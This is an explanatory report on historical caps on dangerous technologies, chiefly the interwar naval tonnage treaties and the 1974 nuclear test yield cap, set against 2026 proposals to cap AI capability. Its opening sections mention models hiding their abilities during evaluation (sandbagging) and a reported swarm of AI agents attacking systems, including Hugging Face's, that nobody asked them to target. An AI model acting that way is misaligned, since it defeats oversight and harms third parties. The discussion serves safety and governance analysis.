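# Historical precedents for legally capping the performance of a dangerous technology

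## What is a cap on performance, and why is one proposed for AI?

A cap on performance forbids versions of a technology that are more powerful than a stated level, but leaves the rest legal and in use. Governments have set such caps on the size of warships, the yield of nuclear tests (the energy an explosion releases), the range of missiles, the enrichment of uranium and the speed of exported computers. Biologists have placed comparable limits on the scale and kind of their own genetic experiments. In 2026 the leaders of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) companies began discussing limits on how fast or how far their models' capabilities should grow.

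### Caps and other kinds of limit

A ban forbids a technology however powerful it is. The 1997 treaty against antipersonnel landmines, for example, outlaws small mines as well as large ones. A limit on numbers restricts how many units a party may own but can leave each unit as powerful as its builders can make it, which is roughly how the Cold War agreements that counted missiles worked. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a historical survey from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists both as standard types of arms control, along with non-proliferation (keeping others from getting the technology) and rules on use in war. It doesn't list caps on performance as a separate type, although its definition of arms control does include "features of weapons".

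A moratorium stops a kind of work temporarily, usually until rules or evidence exist. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose one for AI. Their "Halt" would stop the development and deployment of frontier systems (the most capable of their day) worldwide until researchers had good grounds to think they could resume without catastrophe. Barnett and Scher think this could take decades.

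Like a cap, a reporting threshold is a numerical limit, but crossing it is legal and triggers a duty. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model passes a set amount of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it) must notify the European Commission and meet extra obligations, but may continue.

These categories overlap in practice. A naval treaty can cap the size of each ship and also limit a fleet's total tonnage, and a moratorium that covers only the riskiest experiments works much like a temporary cap. The distinction still matters because a cap can be harder to maintain than a ban. CNAS argues that agreements hold best when the line is simple and obvious, such as "no gas". A cap needs a specific figure, and there is seldom a natural reason to prefer that figure to one ten per cent higher.

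Caps also differ in whether they are mutual or imposed. In a mutual cap, each party accepts the limit on condition that the others do too, as when the United States and the Soviet Union both gave up large underground nuclear tests. In an imposed cap, stronger parties set the limit for someone else. The UN Security Council did this when it restricted the range of Iraq's missiles after the Gulf War, as did the United States and its allies when they restricted sales of fast computers to rival states.

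Mutual and imposed caps differ mostly in the incentives they create. If a party to a mutual cap cheats, its rivals can drop their own restraint in response, and CNAS treats this reciprocity as a key factor in whether states continue to want a limit. The target of an imposed cap gets no restraint in return, so its compliance depends on how closely the stronger parties watch it and what they are ready to do about a breach. Some cases fall between the two. Iran negotiated the limit on its uranium enrichment and received sanctions relief in exchange, but the other side accepted no matching limit. An AI cap would be mutual if American laboratories agreed to it among themselves, but imposed if it were forced on Chinese laboratories by withholding chips.

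### Why most caps use a proxy measure

Almost no cap directly limits the danger its drafters fear. An inspector could not verify, for example, that a country was obeying a treaty clause that banned any navy from being able to win a war in the Pacific. Drafters therefore use a proxy measure, a quantity that stands in for the danger and that inspectors can check. Tonnage was the proxy for a warship's fighting power. For nuclear tests, yield was the proxy for military value, and the strength of the tremor at a distant seismograph was in turn the proxy for yield.

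A cap on performance can fail if designers learn to make the technology more dangerous without increasing the capped quantity, or if two honest observers disagree about how to read the measurement.

The proxies proposed for AI have the same problem. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later training, so a lower loss means a better model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Claude developer Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A limit based only on loss would therefore miss any gains from that stage.

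### The inability argument

Interest in capping AI is closely related to how developers argue that their models are safe. The most orderly way to do this is with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the formal history of safety cases starts in 1965 in the British nuclear industry.

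*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes what a safety case for AI might look like. The developer has to show that the probability of a catastrophe over a fixed period of use is below an acceptable level, for example 0.1 per cent. The paper groups the arguments a developer could make into four kinds and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security firm vouches for the diamond's safety (deference).

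An inability argument is an argument that an AI model is safe because it is unable to cause a catastrophe, whatever it or its users try, even with every restriction removed. To make one, a red team of experts who think like attackers first lists the ways a model could bring about a particular disaster, such as by giving terrorists instructions for a biological weapon. Testing for this directly would be unsafe, so the team devises proxy tasks, which are harmless tasks that any model capable of the dangerous one could also do. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, the model must correctly answer more than half of a set of questions about bioweapon development. The developer then trains the model on human demonstrations of the task, to bring out any ability that ordinary prompting missed. If the model still fails, the developer infers that it could not help with the attack either.

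That inference can fail in several ways. It holds only if the extra training brings out whatever ability exists, and Clymer and colleagues concede that researchers do not understand well when it does. An advanced model might also hide its abilities, which is known as sandbagging. After release, a model may pick up the missing ability from its users or from someone who retrains it. The red team must also be about as inventive as the attackers it imitates, yet outsiders keep finding better scaffolding, the software around a model that extends what it can do. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask for a margin of safety, meaning that the model should fail even at much easier versions of the task, so that a modest improvement would not make it dangerous.

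Later in 2024, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute developed this outline into a template for cyberattack risks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) breaks the main claim, that a model lacks the capabilities to pose an unacceptable risk, into narrower claims. It ties these to particular proxy tasks, the conditions under which testers run them, and the results.

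Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments highly for practicality and for the confidence they can provide, but weak in how well they extend to very capable systems. A model that could automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy, weighted by economic value, could probably also do some of the things on the red team's list, such as earning money on the internet and copying itself there. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise concludes that early safety cases will probably rest on inability, and that developers will need other arguments once their models cross dangerous thresholds. Those other arguments, from control, trustworthiness and deference, still lack well-established methods, and developers will come to depend on them when the stakes are higher.

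This was a forecast in 2024, but by 2026 the strain was visible in the companies' own documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes several claims to show that the danger from misaligned models, those with aims their makers did not intend, is low. The first is that the models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", which is partly an inability argument. The report also acknowledges that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, assessed these claims in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to safeguards or training in good behaviour.

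The argument that models lack dangerous abilities may not hold for much longer. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, found that the abilities that matter for automating AI research were becoming both stronger and harder to measure. Both trends weaken the argument, since a developer can't show that a model lacks an ability without being able to measure it.

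### What a cap would do

A cap would keep AI capability low enough for the inability argument to hold, at least until one of the other arguments can replace it. This is attractive because nobody would have to solve the harder problem of proving that a powerful model is trustworthy before relying on one.

If Clymer and colleagues are right about the model that automates half of cognitive work, a cap low enough to preserve the inability argument would also rule out much of what people want from AI. The cap would have to be even lower to leave a margin for capability gains from scaffolding and retraining after release.

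*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The damage was small. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, thinks that a more capable swarm that behaved no better could have caused a catastrophe, and that such a swarm might be 6 to 12 months away. If he is right, the agents' limited ability was a large part of why the damage was small, and there was little time to set a cap below the dangerous level.

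Leaders of the frontier AI laboratories began discussing limits publicly in the autumn of 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of such companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. Amodei's essay followed on 12 September and called for slower progress, with no fixed ceiling. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed its direction within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, objected that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, and dared the companies to do it without waiting for the government. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed something closer to a cap. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) called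 for "common limits" that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the proposal gave neither a level for the first limit nor a date.

### The precedents and four questions to put to them

People who make these proposals often compare them to arms control. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei has compared a speed limit on self-improving AI to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. Scientific American reported that Anthropic had pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for a coordinated slowdown or pause. The missile-counting treaties limited numbers, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles abolished a whole class of weapon, but neither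 kind of treaty capped performance.

Closer precedents are cited less often. Between the world wars the naval powers capped the size of warships, and later the two superpowers capped the yield of their underground nuclear tests. Outside powers have tried to limit the range of some countries' missiles and the enrichment of their uranium. Biologists restricted experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material joined from different organisms, and governments paused some gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more dangerous. Export controls on computers used a measure of computing power, which makes them the closest precedent for a limit on training compute. Some of these limits were mutual and others were imposed, but each set a threshold of performance or risk, and there is a record of what followed. The gain-of-function pauses were moratoria rather than strict caps, but they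 also depended on separating dangerous work from the rest of a field.

Four questions make such different episodes comparable. The first is how the parties chose the level of the cap. Some levels come from an estimate of danger, others from what a negotiator already owned or what an instrument could detect. The second is how anyone checked compliance, and whether they could do it without seeing secrets that the other side wanted to keep. The third is how people evaded the cap, whether by plain cheating or by building something that complied with the proxy measure but defeated the cap's purpose. The fourth is how the cap ended. A party may leave through an escape clause, a treaty term that lets it exceed or quit the cap under stated conditions, or the technology may change so that the cap no longer matters. The ending also shows whether there was an overhang, meaning progress that builds up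 unseen while a cap holds and appears quickly once the cap ends.

These cases can show how a cap held or failed, but counting the successes among them would not give the odds for a new one, because they are not a random sample of attempts to restrain technology. CNAS calls arms control among states "the exception rather than the rule", so any list of agreed caps leaves out the far more common cases in which rivals never reached agreement. Such a list also favours episodes that produced treaties, inspections and quarrels, because historians can reconstruct those. CNAS also finds that many of the successes concern weapons that were not especially effective, and few people expect advanced AI to be ineffective.

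## How did the naval treaties cap the size of warships?

The oldest of these caps applied to warships. In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan stop building capital ships (battleships and the faster, more thinly armoured battlecruisers) and scrap many of those they had. All three had fleets or building plans that they could no longer comfortably afford. In February 1922 they signed a treaty with France and Italy that kept most of Hughes's plan. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended it, and a third, signed there in 1936, loosened it.

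### Caps per ship and totals per fleet

*Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in the US government series Foreign Relations of the United States, prints the Washington treaty in full. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun with a bore of more than 16 inches. The treaty also limited each navy's total tonnage of capital ships, to 525,000 for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. These totals equal exactly fifteen, nine and five ships of the maximum size. The cap on each ship stopped a navy from using its whole allowance on a few giants that its rivals would have felt obliged to match, while the limit on total tonnage stopped it from building any number of 35,000-ton ships.

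Aircraft carriers had a separate total allowance of 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy. All other surface warships, chiefly cruisers (mid-sized ships for scouting and guarding trade), were limited to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each, but had no limit on total tonnage. According to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), a blog history, Britain thought it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the Americans or Japanese wanted it to have.

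The reference site NavWeaps has the texts of the later treaties, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (1930) and *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936). The main caps changed as follows.

| | Washington, 1922 | London, 1930 | London, 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | Same caps, but almost no new ships before 1937 | 35,000 tons, 14-inch guns (16-inch if any Washington signatory stayed out) |
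| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 tons (33,000 for up to two per navy), 8-inch guns | Same caps, extended to carriers of 10,000 tons or less | 23,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns |
| Cruisers | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | Same caps, with separate limits for ships with guns above and below 6.1 inches | 8,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns |
| Submarines | None | 2,000 tons, 5.1-inch guns, with a few exceptions | 2,000 tons, 5.1-inch guns |
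| Fleet totals | Capital ships and carriers | Also cruisers, destroyers and submarines, for the United States, Britain and Japan | None |

### Where the numbers came from

The caps were mostly based on ships that already existed. Naval Gazing traces the cruiser limit to Britain's Hawkins class. The heaviest new battleships with 16-inch guns on the treaty's lists were Japan's Nagato and Mutsu, at 33,800 tons, so the 35,000-ton battleship cap was slightly above their weight. Britain kept its battlecruiser Hood, which exceeded the cap at 41,200 tons.

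A compromise over the Japanese battleship Mutsu also raised the totals. Hughes had meant to leave each of the three main navies one battleship designed after the battle of Jutland in 1916. Japan would have had to give up the Mutsu, which had entered service only weeks earlier and had been partly paid for by schoolchildren. Japan kept it, and in exchange the Americans finished two more 16-inch ships and Britain was allowed to build two new ones.

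The ratio between the fleets was harder to settle. Japanese planners had calculated that they needed 70 per cent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific, and Hughes offered 60. Japan accepted the lower ratio in return for a freeze on new bases and fortifications in much of the region.

Governments accepted limits for financial reasons. Costlow (2022) argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* that the treaty ratified decisions its signatories had already made. In 1919 Britain had ordered its armed forces to budget on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, privately admitted that there was "no chance" of building the fleet he had planned. Hoffman, a US Marine officer who taught history at the Naval Academy, pointed out in 1991 that Congress had rejected President Wilson's plan for a much larger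 navy two years before the conference met.

Britain later tried to lower the battleship cap. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) describes British proposals for limits of 28,500 tons and 13.5-inch guns in 1927, and 25,000 tons and 12-inch guns in 1930. The Americans refused both times because they expected to fight far from home in the Pacific, where they thought such ships would be inadequate. The British would have operated closer to their bases and were the only power that used 13.5-inch guns.

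### What "standard displacement" counted

A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. That weight changes as the crew burns fuel and eats stores, so the Washington treaty had to specify how full the ship should be. It capped standard displacement, measured in tons of 2,240 pounds. This is the weight of the finished ship, including its engines, armour and guns, with a full crew and all the ammunition, provisions, drinking water and other stores it would carry in war. It excludes fuel and reserve feed water, which is spare water for the boilers.

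The Americans had objected to counting fuel because their ships had to cross the Pacific. Suppose two navies each build a 10,000-ton cruiser, and one needs 3,000 tons of fuel and feed water for ocean voyages while the other needs 1,000 for the Mediterranean. If fuel and feed water counted, the first navy would have 7,000 tons left for the ship and its weapons, and the second would have 9,000. If they didn't, both would have 10,000. The long-range ship would still be somewhat weaker because it needs a bigger hull to hold the fuel, but the gap would be much smaller.

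Designers soon exploited the definition. In the discussion below Naval Gazing's article on the Washington treaty, the blogger and readers give examples, some better attested than others. Some ships had side compartments that could hold liquid to absorb the blast of a torpedo, and a navy could keep these dry in peacetime so that the liquid didn't count. The Americans are said to have relabelled half the ammunition storage in one class of cruisers as "emergency reserves". One reader mentions reserve feed water being used instead of lead to balance gun turrets, though the blogger did not know which navy had done it.

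The United States also stretched a clause that let navies add 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack to existing ships. It applied this allowance to Lexington and Saratoga, two unfinished battlecruisers it was converting into carriers. It officially listed them at 33,000 tons, the most the treaty allowed for a conversion, but their true standard displacement was 36,000 tons.

### Declared figures and no inspectors

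None of the three treaties provided for inspection, and governments reported the details of their own ships. Under the Washington treaty, a government that began building a capital ship or carrier told the others the ship's standard displacement, length, beam (width) and draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline). The 1936 treaty added details such as speed, engine power and guns, and required governments to report all of this at least four months before construction began.

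A ship's dimensions did allow a rough check of its weight, which a naval architect can estimate from the volume of the hull below the waterline. An observer in port can judge length and beam, but draught is harder to judge from outside and changes with the load. No ship sailed in exactly the standard condition, so even a good measurement needed correcting for fuel. Naval Gazing guesses that a navy could hide an overrun of perhaps 30 per cent by reporting a false draught, but that larger overruns would be increasingly obvious.

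Germany was not a party to the Washington treaty. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles had limited it much more tightly, to six armoured ships of up to 10,000 tons and no submarines. In the Anglo-German agreement of June 1935, Britain accepted a German fleet of up to 35 per cent of its own tonnage, provided Germany observed the Washington and London caps. A second agreement in 1937 restated the 35,000-ton limit and added an exchange of building plans.

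The best evidence of German cheating is the testimony that Erich Raeder, the navy's commander, gave at his war crimes trial (Battleship Bismarck Website, *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials*, 1946). The table compares the German figures from his trial with those for one Japanese and one Italian cruiser.

| Ship | Declared tonnage | Actual tonnage | Understated by |
|---|---|---|---|
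| Mogami class (Japan) | No more than the 10,000-ton cap | Over the cap | Up to 3,000 tons |
| Gorizia (Italy) | No more than the 10,000-ton cap | 11,683 | At least 1,683 tons |
| Scharnhorst (Germany) | 26,000 | 31,300 | 5,300 tons |
| Bismarck (Germany) | 35,000 | 41,700 | 6,700 tons |

The Japanese figure is Hoffman's upper limit for Japan's new cruisers as a group. Naval Gazing considers the Mogami class probably the worst offender against the tonnage limits. Gorizia's displacement comes from Military Wiki, a volunteer-edited encyclopedia. The two German ships were 19 and 20 per cent heavier than Germany had declared, an excess that a navy could hide, according to Naval Gazing. A German naval document of February 1938 shows that Germany had also understated their draughts, by a metre for Scharnhorst and 80 centimetres for Bismarck.

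Raeder did not dispute the violation. He said that his designers had added internal bulkheads to make the ships harder to sink, that they had little recent experience of building large warships, and that Germany had reported only the original design figures. This could explain the extra weight, but when the British prosecutor asked why Germany had not notified London of it, Raeder replied, "I cannot tell you that today." According to the trial's description of the 1938 document, Germany had misstated the displacement "for political reasons". The case of Scharnhorst is odder because, at 31,300 tons, the ship was still below the 35,000-ton cap.

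### What the British Admiralty knew

The Royal Navy had early evidence that Italy was exceeding the treaty's weight limit. In August 1936 an explosion of aviation fuel damaged Gorizia off Spain, and the ship put into the British base at Gibraltar for repairs. According to the naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island, dockyard workers and naval staff there could easily tell that the ship was much too heavy, and they quietly told their superiors. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, never raised the matter with the Italian government.

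The evidence about Bismarck was more ambiguous. Britain's chief warship designer took the ship's reported broad beam and shallow draught as signs that Germany meant to use it in the Baltic against the Soviet Union. The false draught may have misled the British about the ship's purpose as well as its weight. By early 1937 some naval intelligence officers suspected that the Germans were lying, but Weapons and Warfare, a popular history site, describes their view as politically inconvenient while Britain was trying to appease Hitler.

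Accusing a government of cheating on its declarations would also have been risky. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, this amounted to an accusation of breaking international law, with consequences far beyond naval affairs, and Britain lacked solid enough proof. The 1936 treaty let parties exceed the caps if an outside power built an oversized ship, but it had no procedure for dealing with a party that lied.

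Joseph Maiolo, whose article *'I Believe the Hun is Cheating'* (1996) concerns British technical intelligence on the German navy, argues in a later book that the Admiralty's enthusiasm for naval diplomacy with Germany was far more rational than earlier studies had suggested, according to a summary by the bookseller Ex Libris. *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* describes the book as showing that Hitler ignored his naval staff and so acted to Britain's advantage. By Raeder's account, Germany stayed within its total battleship tonnage until the war, which supports Maiolo's view. If the total held, Britain could plan its own fleet around it, and a public quarrel over 6,700 tons might have made that impossible.

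### Legal ways around the caps

After 1922, navies got around the treaties without lying by building cruisers right up to the limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. A slightly larger ship would have counted as a capital ship, and the signatories could start almost no capital ships for ten years. Hoffman reports that by 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers built or under construction, compared with 155,000 for the United States. Costlow quotes the naval historian Stephen Roskill, who concluded that the conference had "ensured a substantial increase in the size and armament" of cruisers.

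The 1930 treaty tried to stop the race by limiting cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches to eighteen for the United States, fifteen for Britain and twelve for Japan. Cruisers with smaller guns had a separate tonnage total but could still displace 10,000 tons each, so navies began building large cruisers with small guns. Japan designed the Mogami class with 6-inch guns, but a reader of Naval Gazing notes that the circular mounts under the turrets were the same size as those for 8-inch guns, which would have made it easier to fit the larger guns later. The class took advantage of the treaty's gun classification and also broke the tonnage cap.

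The first treaty counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not use up a navy's carrier allowance. Japan laid down the small carrier Ryūjō in 1929, while this gap was open. In 1930 the drafters closed the gap by changing the definition to cover a carrier "whatever its displacement".

Germany built its "pocket battleships" in response to the Treaty of Versailles, which capped the size of its armoured ships but allowed powerful guns. It put 28-centimetre (11-inch) guns on a hull about the size of a cruiser's, while cruisers built under the naval treaties could carry guns no larger than 8 inches. The design was a clever use of the rules, but Germany also cheated on the size cap. At his trial, Raeder corrected the combined tonnage of the three ships from 30,000 to about 34,000, or roughly 1,300 tons over the cap for each.

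The largest shift was towards aircraft carriers. *The Washington Naval Treaty*, by the US Navy historians Somogyi and Blanton (2022), explains that in 1922 the powers had used nearly all of their battleship allowances but almost none of their carrier allowances. The treaty let each navy convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States turned two battlecruisers into *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*.

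The cap on battleships pushed money towards aircraft carriers, although the treaties capped carriers too. Few admirals had wanted this shift. Hoffman found that the US Navy's planners put new carriers last in their budget requests during the 1920s, behind the modernisation of battleships, and that in 1934 they sought seven battleships and one carrier. Carriers proved more useful than battleships in the Second World War, but the treaties' drafters had not foreseen their importance.

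### How the caps ended

The Washington treaty was to remain in force until the end of 1936, and to continue after that unless a party gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934. At the next London conference it demanded an end to the ratio that kept its navy smaller than those of Britain and the United States, and its delegation walked out when they refused. The limits on each navy's total tonnage lapsed, but the United States, Britain and France kept caps on individual ships in the treaty of 1936.

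That treaty let a party at war suspend its obligations. If a power outside the treaty built a ship that broke the caps, the parties would consult, and after three months each could depart from the caps as far as it thought necessary. The limit on battleship guns would also rise from 14 inches back to 16 if any of the five Washington powers had not accepted the 14-inch limit by April 1937.

The gun clause hurt Britain, which had proposed the lower limit. Guns took so long to make that the Admiralty had to order those for its 1937 battleships by late 1936, before Japan had said whether it would accept the limit. Britain ordered 14-inch guns. When Japan refused in April 1937, it was too late to change them, but the Americans, on a slightly later schedule, could still fit 16-inch guns to the North Carolina class.

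The 35,000-ton cap lasted a little longer. Japan would not say what it was building, and Britain and the United States suspected battleships of at least 43,000 tons. In March 1938 they and France began to discuss a higher cap under the clause on outside powers. The Americans wanted at least 45,000 tons. Britain preferred about 40,000, partly because its home dockyards could not take ships wider than 110 feet. On 30 June the three countries signed a protocol for 45,000 tons, and Britain signed a similar one with Germany. The navy minister, Duff Cooper, told the House of Commons that this was the lowest figure on which they could agree. He said Britain would stay at 40,000 for the time being and trusted that other European powers would do the same (Hansard, 1938). Italy joined the protocol that December (UK Parliament, *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936*, 1938).

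The new cap was high enough to make a ship of Bismarck's true size legal, as Raeder's lawyer pointed out at Nuremberg, but far too low to match what Japan was building. Yamato and its sister Musashi were about twice the old cap. Hoffman argues that they did not violate the treaties, since Japan began work on the first of them in 1937, after its treaty limits had expired. But Japan had started the design in 1934, a modest example of overhang. The United States built the Iowa class to the new 45,000-ton limit, and Britain laid down two ships of about 40,500 tons in 1939. By then Hitler had renounced the naval agreement with Britain. Japan had also begun two 25,000-ton carriers free of treaty limits, and the US Navy was designing the larger Essex class.

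### Did the treaties work?

Navy General Board writes that of the six powers working on new battleships in the mid-1930s, only Britain, France and the United States felt bound by the limits. On this view, the treaties constrained only countries willing to comply. Tonnage records partly support this, though the United States had also stretched the rules with Lexington and Saratoga.

The countries that cheated still kept some of the rules. Japan completed no new battleship during the fifteen years when the treaties stopped construction, and a new battleship would have been much easier to detect than an extra thousand tons on an existing design. Naval Gazing argues that the caps limited even the cheating, because it was better to face a "10,000-ton" cruiser that really displaced 12,000 tons than a 20,000-ton ship with 10-inch guns. Hoffman adds that the extra weight of Japan's cruisers had no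 visible effect on the battles of the Second World War, most of which were decided by air power, tactics or training.

Costlow argues that the treaties weakened the countries that kept to them, because they encouraged Britain and the United States to expect further agreements. In his view, politicians therefore would not pay for ships they might soon have to scrap, and both countries rearmed too slowly when Japan became a threat. Hoffman thinks the American fleet would have been no larger without the treaties. In 1936 the United States was still more than 50,000 tons below its carrier allowance, and President Hoover had requested no new ships during his term. Hoffman's argument is stronger for the United States, since Congress was already refusing to pay for a larger navy in 1919, before the treaties. Costlow's argument fits Britain better. He cites a study which found that hopes of further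 disarmament made it awkward for the Admiralty even to ask for carriers.

Hone (1979), in *The Effectiveness of the "Washington Treaty" Navy*, gives a more demanding standard. In his view, the Washington treaty was meant to leave each signatory just enough force to defend itself, while making victory too uncertain for anyone to risk a war. Japan took that risk in December 1941. Costlow quotes a paper from that September in which the Japanese government warned that American naval power would overtake Japan's after the following autumn, and he partly blames the treaties for creating this opportunity. But by then the limits on the total size of the American fleet had been gone for nearly five years. Japan hurried in 1941 because the United States had finally begun to build a large fleet.

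## How was the 150-kiloton cap on nuclear tests chosen and checked?

The naval treaties relied on each government to report the size of its own ships. When the United States and the Soviet Union capped the yield of their underground nuclear tests in 1974, each could check the other's tests from thousands of miles away with seismometers, but they argued for more than a decade about what the readings meant.

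The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 3 July 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but it allowed underground tests after the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on how many inspections a complete ban would need.

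### From 75 kilotons to 150

Nixon and Brezhnev had hoped to agree on limits for long-range nuclear weapons that summer, but neither had won agreement at home on what forces his country should keep. A testing treaty would still let them call the summit a success. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe how the American figure doubled. The director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had recommended a cap of 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow. Before the Soviets could respond, Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, raised the offer to 150, because he had heard from Washington overnight that the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, would accept nothing lower.

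Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could readily monitor a cap at any of the three levels, so checking compliance did not require the higher figure. Van der Vink, who worked for a seismologists' consortium, and Paine, of the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, think the United States most likely chose 150 kilotons because it would interfere least with its weapons programme. The cap also removed a possible Soviet advantage in testing large weapons. The United States could no longer hold large tests in Nevada because earlier ones had caused damage in Las Vegas, and tests at its other site, the Alaskan island of Amchitka, raised political and environmental problems. The Soviet Union had a remote Arctic site, Novaya Zemlya, where American experts believed it had tested at up to about 3,000 kilotons.

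The cap hindered weapons designers little because a thermonuclear weapon has two stages. A fairly small nuclear explosion, the primary, produces x-rays that compress and ignite the secondary, which supplies most of the energy. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, infer from testing patterns and officials' statements that primaries yielded no more than about 10 to 30 kilotons. A laboratory could therefore test the primary at full strength under the cap, with or without a weakened secondary, and work out how the complete weapon would perform. Richard Wagner, a Pentagon official, said in 1986 that this gave "continued reasonable assurance" that a design would work at full yield. Missiles were also becoming more accurate, which reduced the need for very large warheads.

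*The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington think tank, argued that the cap did much greater harm to US weapons development. It argued that the United States had to use older warhead designs for its new MX and Trident II missiles because only those designs had been tested at full yield. It also argued that the cap prevented the development of the larger warheads needed to destroy heavily protected Soviet targets. However, most of these effects lay in the future, because before the cap took effect the United States had time to test the warheads it was already developing.

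### Two years of larger tests

The cap did not take effect until the end of March 1976. The delay gave negotiators time to finish a companion treaty on nuclear explosions for civil engineering, but it also let both countries keep testing underground at any yield. The United States used the time to test prototypes of new missile warheads and bombs at about 300 to 1,050 kilotons, or two to seven times the cap. Roger Batzel, director of the Lawrence Livermore warhead design laboratory, told the Senate in 1987 that these tests had supplied enough data to certify the yields of the MX and Trident II warheads and the B83 bomb. He added that American analysts normally assumed the Soviet Union had done the same.

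This surge made the cap less restrictive, but it also reduced the benefit of cheating. Each government believed the other already had the data for its next generation of large weapons, so a cheater would have learned little from an occasional test slightly above 150 kilotons.

The companion agreement, the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, applied the same cap of 150 kilotons to each peaceful explosion. Without this limit, either country could have tested a large warhead by calling it a peaceful explosion. Gerald Ford and Brezhnev signed the treaty in May 1976. It allowed groups of simultaneous explosions to total as much as 1,500 kilotons. The Soviet Union set off more than 100 nuclear explosions for purposes such as digging canals, making underground stores for gas and fracturing rock to release oil, until environmental protests stopped its programme in 1988. The United States carried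 out its last peaceful explosion in 1973.

Designers cannot predict exactly how powerful a new device will be, so both treaties came with an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. People in the field called this the "whoops" clause. Without it, a government that wanted to comply would have had to aim well below 150 kilotons.

The Senate did not approve either treaty in the 1970s. President Carter withdrew both to pursue a complete test ban, which he thought would do more to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The two governments said they would observe the cap anyway.

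### How seismologists estimate yield

Estimating the yield of a distant explosion takes two steps. The first is to measure its seismic magnitude, usually from P waves, which travel through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air and normally reach a recording station first. Seismologists at each station measure the height of the largest wave in the first few seconds and divide it by the duration of one cycle. They take the logarithm and add a term for distance, because waves weaken as they travel. They then average the results from many stations.

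The second step is to convert the magnitude into a yield, using this formula:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

Here M is the magnitude and q is the yield in kilotons. Seismologists find the constants A and B by plotting the magnitudes of past explosions whose yields they know. The US government kept its own values secret, but Evernden, a government geophysicist, and Marsh, a defence analyst, published an equation for large tests in Nevada that amounts to A = 3.96 and B = 0.8. With those values, a Nevada test of 150 kilotons has a magnitude of about 5.7. A tenfold increase in yield adds only 0.8 to the magnitude, so an error of just 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third.

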